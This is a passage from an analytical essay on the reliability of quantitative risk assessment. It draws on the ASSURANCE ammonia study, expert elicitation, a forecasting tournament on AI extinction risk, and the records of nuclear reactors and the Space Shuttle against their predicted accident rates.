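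The Statement treats safety and public permission as separate requirements. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people didn't want a few companies to control it. Public enthusiasm would not be enough without scientific agreement. This rule is stricter than letting AI developers set their own limits, and it reflects the difference between estimating a risk and being entitled to accept it.

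The Statement doesn't say how anyone would measure public support, how large a majority would be enough, or which countries would have to agree. If only Americans voted, they would be accepting the risk for everyone else. If every country had a veto, a single government could keep the prohibition in place permanently, even for people who might die without the technology's benefits.

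## Whether independent assessors reach the same numbers

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a technology falls below it. The second premise is that assessors can estimate the danger accurately enough to do this. One way to test the premise is to have several competent teams assess the same installation and then compare their estimates.

### Two exercises on ammonia

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams assess the risks of the same ammonia store. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in *Uncertainties in chemical risk assessment* (1992). The teams' final figures differed greatly, but Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou say in *ASSURANCE* (2000) that the causes of the differences could not be traced in enough detail.

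A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the exercise, in which seven European teams assessed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site and questioned the staff.

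Each team began with its own list of hazards. The lists differed considerably in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. This supports the first premise, at least for a familiar chemical in a familiar kind of plant. The teams then assessed the same 11 accidents. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail.

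| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest | The same ratio after teams agreed on basic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2 in 100 million | 4 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 in 10 million | 3.7 in 1,000 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 in 1 million | 5.8 in 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
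| 20-inch pipe breaks | 8.8 in 10 million | 9 in 100,000 | 100 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 5 in 10 million | 1.3 in 100,000 | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 in 1 billion | 2.3 in 10 million | 150 | 3,100 |

Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings about the plant. One team assessed 10 metres of the pipe that fed the store, and another assessed 1,000. The team with the lowest estimate for the 10-inch pipe thought it was in use for 20 hours a year, while the team with the highest thought 8,000. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff and some ambiguous descriptions of the accidents, problems that a real assessment might avoid. They therefore gave every team the same lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The highest estimate for the 10-inch pipe was then only six times the lowest.

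For the truck's unloading arm, the new assumptions hardly brought the estimates closer together. Teams used different databases of failure rates and disagreed about which causes to include. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found published failure rates only for the first, so it guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would be about 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. The team's figure may be too high, but it had looked hard for ways the arm could fail, so the other teams' figures may instead be too low.

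The teams disagreed about the consequences too. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof would fail. If a ship's tank ruptured, the teams expected anything from 8 to 60 per cent of the spilled ammonia to evaporate. Their estimates of how far the gas could travel in a light wind and still kill about 1 per cent of the people exposed ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

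The spread was smaller for some measures of the plant's total risk. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where a permanent resident would face at least a 1 in 1 million annual risk of death, with an average radius of 820 to 1,676 metres. At 1 in 100,000, the range was wider, from 125 to 1,310 metres. All six teams that calculated frequencies also agreed that the plant would break the Dutch limit on accidents with many deaths. The organisers had invented an unrealistically dense population around the plant, and the teams' estimates of how many people a 1 in 100,000 accident would kill ranged from 20 to 2,000, against a limit of 10. The large disagreement didn't affect the verdict because every estimate was above the limit. Similarly, a developer could rely on an uncertain assessment if the technology met the limit on every competent team's figures.

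### What disagreement and agreement show

After the teams had agreed on the basic facts, their frequency estimates for the ship's unloading arm still ranged from once in 125 years to once in about 77,000 years. Whatever the true frequency is, at least four of the six estimates must be off by more than a factor of two, and comparing them doesn't show which ones.

The teams might not have noticed this on their own. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on systems reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An assessor working alone can therefore report an honest range that excludes most of the estimates other experts would have given.

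Agreement between teams is weaker evidence that a figure is right when they used the same inputs. Two of the teams gave exactly the same figure for the ship's arm, 4.8 in 10,000 a year, because both multiplied a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per ship by eight ships a year. They would have agreed just as closely if that rate had been wrong by a factor of 100. Similarly, when two safety arguments share an assumption, the second adds little to the first.

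Regulators can get assessors to agree more closely by prescribing the method. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes Dutch guidelines that prescribe models and many of their input values. This makes it easier to treat two factories alike, which is an advantage when the law sets a numerical limit. But if every ASSURANCE team had followed the same guidelines, much of the spread in their results would have disappeared without anyone learning more about ammonia. Abrahamsson also worries that prescribed methods discourage assessors from developing better models or finding data about the particular site.

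### Whether anyone can check the total

The way to find out which team is right is to compare the estimates with what happens, but serious accidents are too rare. Suppose a developer claims that a plant's annual risk of disaster is at most 1 in 1 million. To be 95 per cent confident of this from the plant's record alone, a regulator would need n years without a disaster, where:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05

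A single plant would take about 3 million years to supply the evidence. A thousand identical plants would supply it in 3,000 years, provided that nobody changed them during that time. Larger risks are easier to check, and reactors and the Space Shuttle have had enough accidents for a rough comparison with the estimates.

Parts of an assessment are also easier to check than the total. HSE (2022), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, presented a comparison of computer models of gas clouds with measured concentrations. In one group of models, some predictions agreed well with the measurements, but outliers produced an overall spread of a factor of 10 to 100. With the measurements, the modellers could at least see which predictions were the outliers.

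*The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (Rae, McDermid and Alexander, 2012) argues that people's faith in risk estimates rests on logical reasoning without empirical support, and that existing evidence shows human reasoning about risk to be highly unreliable. A later paper, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid), finds too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose.

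Defenders reply that critics are describing bad assessments, and that good ones work. Rae and his co-authors answer that this distinction helps only if people can recognise the flaws in a particular assessment. They propose a "maturity model", which organises known flaws so that reviewers can look for them. A regulator would have good reason to reject an assessment that failed such a review, but one that passed could still be wrong, because reviewers may not recognise a new kind of mistake. The estimates may be right, but because they haven't been validated, a very low figure for a whole plant needs other support, such as a large margin or safeguards that work even if the figure is mistaken.

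### Scoring the experts

Where there are no failure records, assessors often ask experts for their judgement. Roger Cooke, an American mathematician, developed the Classical Model to test that judgement before assessors rely on it. Experts answer the assessment's questions and about ten calibration questions from their field, whose true answers the analyst knows or can find out.

In a common version, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure for each quantity. The true value should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure, 50 per cent of being below the middle one and 95 per cent of being below the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten will fall outside the range from low to high.

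The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If two of the ten answers fall outside the expert's ranges, one at each end, and the rest are split evenly, four above and four below the expert's middle figures, the score is about 0.83. If four fall outside, two at each end, and the rest are still evenly split, the score is about 0.10. With six outside, three at each end, it is about 0.002.

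A second score is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could say that every pump lasts between one second and a million years and never be wrong. The analyst multiplies the two scores to set the weight of each expert's answers in the final estimate. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight.

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* covers 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even though they were answering questions about their own subjects. A title or a long career is therefore poor evidence that someone's probabilities are reliable.

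Weighting experts by performance seems to help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions that set the weights, which favours the method. Researchers can make the test fairer by setting the weights with some calibration questions and testing them on the others. They can rarely check the answers to the questions the study was meant to address, because those events seldom happen while it is running.

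The method also assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the other questions. That is plausible if all the questions are about the same kind of pump, but much less certain if the calibration questions are about next year's AI systems and the important question is about human extinction.

### A tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were roughly half subject experts and half superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting near-term events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally considered other teams'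 arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast better.

The median expert on AI gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of that. The two groups did not converge, despite months of discussion and a reward for persuading each other.

A factor of eight, though smaller than the differences in the ammonia results, can change a decision. In one of Jones's cases, faster economic growth justified a risk of extinction of up to 1.9 per cent. By that standard, AI development would be acceptable under the superforecasters' estimate but not under the experts'.

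Each side can explain why the other might be biased. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, while superforecasters built their records on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right. These explanations may be true, but they don't show which estimate is better.

Some evidence on the participants' accuracy has since arrived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. On AI, both expected too little progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved on three tests:

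| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts predicted the results of all three tests more accurately. That is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figure if it depended on expecting slow progress in AI. It doesn't establish the experts' 3 per cent, because someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge whether capable systems will escape control or whether people will stop them in time. The three tests also measure related abilities, so their results aren't independent evidence. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, even an enormous record of forecasts may not reveal who overestimates the probability of very rare disasters.

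### Ranking weaknesses or certifying a total

Defenders of risk assessment have a good reply to much of this. They say an assessment can show which parts of a system are most dangerous even if its total is unreliable. Abrahamsson quotes chemical industry guidance saying that uncertainty may affect a ranking less than it affects an absolute figure, because the same methods and assumptions produce all the estimates. If an assessor's estimates are all ten times too high, a valve that is four times as dangerous as another will still come out as four times as dangerous.

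The ASSURANCE results give this reply some support. In the first round, four of the six teams that calculated frequencies rated an accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. After the teams agreed on the basic facts, all six did, although their highest estimate was about 600 times their lowest. The plant's owner could reasonably start by improving the arm without knowing which estimate was right.

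The seventh team, which had counted barriers, ranked the same accident among the least likely because several independent failures had to happen first. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not very informative unless someone also judges how good each one is. Even so, the different result shows that a ranking can depend on the method, and no ranking can include a hazard that nobody has noticed.

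Ranking risks is not enough to justify proceeding, because an acceptable level of risk is an absolute number. If a developer ranks ten weaknesses and fixes the worst five, the system is probably safer, but the developer may still not know whether the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to stop in the first case but could proceed in the second.

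The fifth premise also cannot easily rely on errors cancelling out. Abrahamsson points out that errors are more likely to cancel when the options are very similar, such as two routes for the same road, than when the comparison is between moving dangerous goods by road and by rail. They are even less likely to cancel in a comparison between developing a technology and pausing it. The risk of developing it depends on how the technology behaves, while the risk of a pause depends largely on what rivals and governments do, so there is no reason to expect a mistake in one estimate to appear in the other.

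## Predicted and observed accident rates in reactors and the Space Shuttle

Before any reactor meltdowns or Shuttle losses had happened, engineers and officials estimated how likely they were. The world's power reactors have since run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011. There have been enough disasters in both programs to roughly check those estimates.

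### One in a million

In 1957 Congress was about to limit the nuclear industry's liability and wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a report called WASH-740 that an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage if the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely this was. The commission settled on a chance of about 1 in a million a year for each reactor, though it conceded that the true figure was unknown and would stay that way.

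Brookhaven updated the report in 1965. Because reactors had grown, the estimated worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put that figure in context, the commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident from operating records. The records were so short that the contractor could conclude only that major accidents happened at most once every 500 reactor-years. A fleet of 1,000 reactors could therefore have up to two a year. A second estimate of the probability, based partly on judgement, was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. The commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission didn't publish the update.

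Manufacturers were just as confident. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it needed to at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, called this figure "nonsense". American, Canadian and British experts put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. Their event trees and fault trees covered thousands of possible accidents, and included equipment failures and mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. The team then estimated the harm by combining possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census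 data in 140,000 ways.

They found that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, 50 times the old figure of 1 in a million. With the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. Wellock says the results surprised even Rasmussen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

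Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, with less than one death and under $1 million of damage in the most likely case. In the executive summary, they put an American's annual chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from cars, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from an accident at any of 100 reactors. They estimated that a reactor accident that killed at least 1,000 people was as unlikely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

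For reactors, these comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear power, lists the study's worst-case results as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. The summary reported cancers as cases per year, beside the number that would occur anyway. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance, it gave 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million people who would normally have 17,000. The extra cancers would be hard to detect, but over 30 years they would total about 5,000.

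Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, who saw the study's value for public relations. The commission's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Rasmussen's team was more careful. They left the question of what risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society". They also conceded that nobody could prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

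### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in 1975, asked seven outside experts to review the study. Their chairman was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called fault trees and event trees a sound method but could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low.

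The reviewers found reasons to think the study had overestimated the risk and reasons to think it had underestimated it. The study gave no credit for people's ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. But it dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team claimed. They were sure only that the margins of error were "greatly understated". Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

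One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience had already shown. If reactors have run for a combined 200 years without a melt, that record supports a rate below roughly 1 in 70 per reactor per year, and support for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 has to come from the analysis.

The industry disagreed about whether Rasmussen's estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis findings with earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, concludes that his average was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low, and that his margins of error were too small by a factor of 13. Science Applications, the firm that made this comparison, reported in 1982 that his figures were too low. Another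 industry body replied that the firm's new estimates were 30 times too high. Earlier comparisons of chemical risk assessors found a similar spread in estimates.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman sent Congress letters enclosing a statement that the commission no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported wider use of the method, and its staff could still rank possible accidents. But anyone comparing reactors with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty von Hippel had raised.

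Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators couldn't tell from their instruments that the valve was open. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Defenders of the study rightly point out that Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and operator error as major dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation both gave these dangers too little priority. The team had anticipated this kind of accident, and the regulator had been slow to act on their findings. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, note that the team's estimate of how often emergency cooling would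 fail left out an important factor, inadequate control-room instruments.

### Counting the core melts

Three Mile Island is still the only core melt at an American plant of the type Rasmussen studied. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry*, the country had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years. That comes to roughly 4,100 reactor-years, and closed plants bring the total to about 5,000. At 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. If melts are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is:

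1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22 per cent

One core melt is therefore unsurprising, and the American record is consistent with the 1975 figure. But the record is only weak evidence for that figure, because one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any true rate from about one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000.

Stopping the count just after an accident makes any forecast look worse. A critic could do this by stopping in March 1979, when American reactors had run for a combined 400 years or so and the predicted chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2 per cent.

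The worldwide record includes two more disasters. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators switched off safety systems during a test in April 1986, and the reactor exploded. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its backup power, causing three reactor cores to melt. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists these and Three Mile Island in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* as the only significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and his co-authors give the earlier totals.

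| Record | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Accidents that happened | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | about 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, up to Chernobyl | about 4,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8% |
| World, as of 2014 | about 15,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |
| World today | about 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The observed world rate is now 1 accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, three times the 1975 forecast. If the forecast were correct, a record at least this bad would occur by chance 8 per cent of the time. The world total therefore counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it by the usual 5 per cent standard. The forecast would have failed that test in 2014, and another accident soon would probably make it fail again.

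The result also depends on which accidents are counted. Counting each of Fukushima's three melted cores separately brings the total to five, and the same formula gives a 0.4 per cent chance of at least five. But that formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Adding the partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 instead also brings the total to five, with separate causes. Those reactors were gas-cooled, however, and Rasmussen's team studied only the two water-cooled designs common in the United States. Excluding other designs also removes Chernobyl, which leaves two accidents. If three-quarters of the world's reactor-years belong to the designs he studied, he would have expected 0.75 accidents, and the chance of at least two is 17 per cent.

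The more optimistic estimates fit the record much less well. If core melts happened once in a million reactor-years, the chance of three or more so far would be about 1 in 750,000. If Rasmussen's figure had been 12 times too high, as the industry comparison concluded, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

A single average can also hide large differences between plants. Rasmussen's team examined two plants in detail and applied the results to 100. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of a successor study, NUREG-1150, in 1989, and the final version assessed five plants separately. For accidents that started inside the plant, the average estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 a year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 1 in 3,000 a year at Zion in Illinois. If a fleet included a few plants like Zion, most of its accidents could happen there.

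The forecasts of harm were less accurate than the forecasts of frequency. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, as Rasmussen's team would have expected, but insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, when the most likely damage was supposed to be under $1 million. The largest damage the team considered was $14 billion outside the plant, or nearly $70 billion in 2016 money, with a probability of 1 in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of compensation and clean-up around Fukushima at 13.5 trillion yen, or about $117 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because land and compensation rules differ between the two countries and three cores melted at Fukushima instead of one. Even so, the team's $14 billion accident was supposed to be close to the worst physically possible, and a more expensive one happened within 36 years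 of the forecast.

### Whether an accident counts against the estimates

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer identified four ways experts defend reactor risk assessments after a disaster. Some say the assessment never failed, because the disaster was more extreme than anything the plant was meant to withstand. Some say the accident is irrelevant elsewhere, because other countries have different reactors and better regulators. Others blame people who broke the rules. The rest admit the assessment was wrong but say engineers have since corrected it.

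After Chernobyl, Western experts pointed out that their reactors had a different design and strong containment buildings. After Fukushima, they pointed to Japan's weak regulator and its exposure to tsunamis. Downer complains that experts declare each accident irrelevant to other reactors, so no accident ever reduces confidence in the estimates as a whole.

Any one of these defences may be correct. Chernobyl's reactor became more reactive as its cooling water turned to steam, a danger that American water-cooled reactors were designed to avoid. But a count that excludes the accident for this reason should also exclude all the years that reactors of Chernobyl's type ran safely. The same applies to the claim that engineers have fixed the problem. If accidents at old reactors are not evidence about new ones, neither are decades of safe operation, and a new design starts with no record. Its developer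 must rely entirely on the analysis, where von Hippel's doubt applies most strongly.

Fukushima also shows that it can be hard to distinguish an unforeseeable accident from a neglected one. Rasmussen's team had considered tsunamis and judged the risk negligible, provided that designers allowed for the largest waves expected. Fukushima's owner had designed for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company had not raised its defences when one of about 14 metres arrived. Benjamin and his co-authors treat the accident as a known risk. They concede that others would call it an underappreciated one, and that one case isn't enough to decide which description is right.

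### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some disasters were inevitable however well people assessed the risk. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two features make a system dangerous. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw or can understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly and rigidly from the last that nobody can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a blocked water supply, a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light were each minor, but together they overwhelmed the operators within minutes. Adding safeguards may not help, because every new valve or alarm can interact with the other parts. Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear power.

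His theory gives a reason fault trees will always miss some accidents, but it doesn't predict how often those accidents will happen. A disaster can be inevitable in the long run and still so rare that the technology is worth having. Civil aviation is also complex and tightly coupled, yet it has become very safe. Fukushima fits the theory poorly too, since one large wave caused the accident and no obscure interaction was needed.

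Nuclear power's low death toll is a stronger reply to Perrow. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, compares energy sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths vary widely, but even 50,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.5, since reactors have generated around 100,000 terawatt-hours.

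That is a good argument for the fifth premise, that going ahead was better than the alternative, at least where the alternative was coal. It doesn't support the second premise, because nuclear power could have been the better choice even if every estimate of its accident rate had been wrong, as long as the accidents killed few people. The evidence also took decades of operation to collect, so nobody could have offered it in 1957.

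### The Shuttle's forecasts

The Space Shuttle provides a clearer test, because everyone agrees on the number of flights and losses. Seven astronauts died when *Challenger* broke apart during the 25th launch, in January 1986, and seven more died when *Columbia* broke apart during its return from the 113th flight, in February 2003.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Benjamin and his colleagues report two other early forecasts, by the analysts Wiggins and Weatherwax.

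| Forecast | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins (his highest figure) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The managers' estimate was clearly wrong. The engineers' estimate fits the record well. Weatherwax's also fits, since his rate gives about a 1 in 4 chance of two losses or fewer.

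Better evidence was available before the first Shuttle was lost. NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman allowed for the early failures of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the study had carried no people, and for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

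Estimates for the Shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines showed a similar pattern. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds a mission, that gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that NASA hadn't solved.

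No Shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure, so the consultant may have overestimated the risk. If the true risk had been 2 in 100 per mission, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been under 7 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would have been 26 per cent.

### How risky the early flights were

NASA later estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the Shuttle's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of experience, to earlier versions of the vehicle. Benjamin and his co-authors report the resulting chance of losing the crew on the first flight as 1 in 12. A press account of NASA's analysis on collectSPACE, a space history site, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On any of these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

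These estimates have a weakness of their own, since the analysts knew which parts had failed. If the figures on collectSPACE are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was:

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ ≈ 7 per cent

Either NASA was lucky or the later analysis somewhat exaggerates the early danger.

Those 24 safe flights were also weak evidence for the managers' estimate. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, 24 successes in a row were almost certain. But if it was 1 in 100, there was still a 79 per cent chance of the same result, so the flights should hardly have changed anyone's mind about which figure was right. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two disasters revealed them. Benjamin and his colleagues report that the risk also rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon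 to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, and more debris began to strike the Shuttle. A piece of foam from the tank later made the hole in *Columbia*'s wing.

### How warnings became normal

The solid rockets that destroyed *Challenger* had rubber seals, called O-rings, in the joints between their sections. Hot gas had eroded the seals on several earlier flights. The worst erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and NASA's reviewers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the joint to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion showed that they didn't understand the joint.

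He found the same loosening of standards in the main engines. NASA had originally allowed an engine to fly only half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. As cracks appeared in the turbine blades, officials applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. They then let blades run for as long as it had taken the earliest crack to appear, and finally counted only a broken blade as a failure.

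Feynman blamed management, which he said exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether to impress outsiders or to reassure itself. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years studying NASA's records. She found little evidence that people knowingly broke rules to meet a schedule. Engineers and managers had examined each new sign of damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and recorded the decision through the proper channels. Each decision then became the standard for the next, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

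The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers invent a low figure, an honest outsider can expose them. Vaughan's explanation is a bigger problem for the case for proceeding, because a sincere team that follows every procedure can still raise the level of risk it accepts a little at a time. On the night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer warned that cold weather would stiffen the seals. NASA's rules required proof that a launch was safe, but by then the agency was asking for proof that it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't prove that the launch would fail, and their own managers overruled them.

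Vaughan's explanation fits the O-rings better than it fits the figure of 1 in 100,000. Nobody reached that number by gradually accepting small deviations, and the rocket records that contradicted it were available. The *Columbia* investigators found both problems again in 2003. NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue, and its managers rejected engineers' requests for images of the damaged wing.

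### Errors of method and errors of institutions

To estimate how much of the error came from the method, Benjamin and his colleagues reran the Shuttle's final risk model without the lessons of the two disasters. This showed what a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. The actual risk was about five times that estimate just before *Challenger*'s last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight. For reactors, they compared the 1975 forecast with the accidents that followed and concluded that the true risk at the time was four to ten times the forecast.

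The institutions' errors were far larger. If the early flights carried a risk of 1 in 10, NASA's managers underestimated it by a factor of 10,000. The one-in-a-million figure for a core melt was too low by a factor of about 150. In both cases, a formal assessment would have made the official figure much more accurate, and Rasmussen's did so for reactors even though the officials who commissioned it wanted reassurance.

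Some failures came from omissions in the method. Rasmussen's team left out the control-room instruments and had no good way to measure common-cause failures, and nobody at the time could model operators who deliberately switched off safety systems, as happened at Chernobyl. Other failures were institutional. Institutions withheld the 1965 update, ignored the rocket records, and published a summary that, in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, presented low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". Some failures had both causes, as at Fukushima, where the plant's owner had a nearly correct calculation but did not act on it in time.

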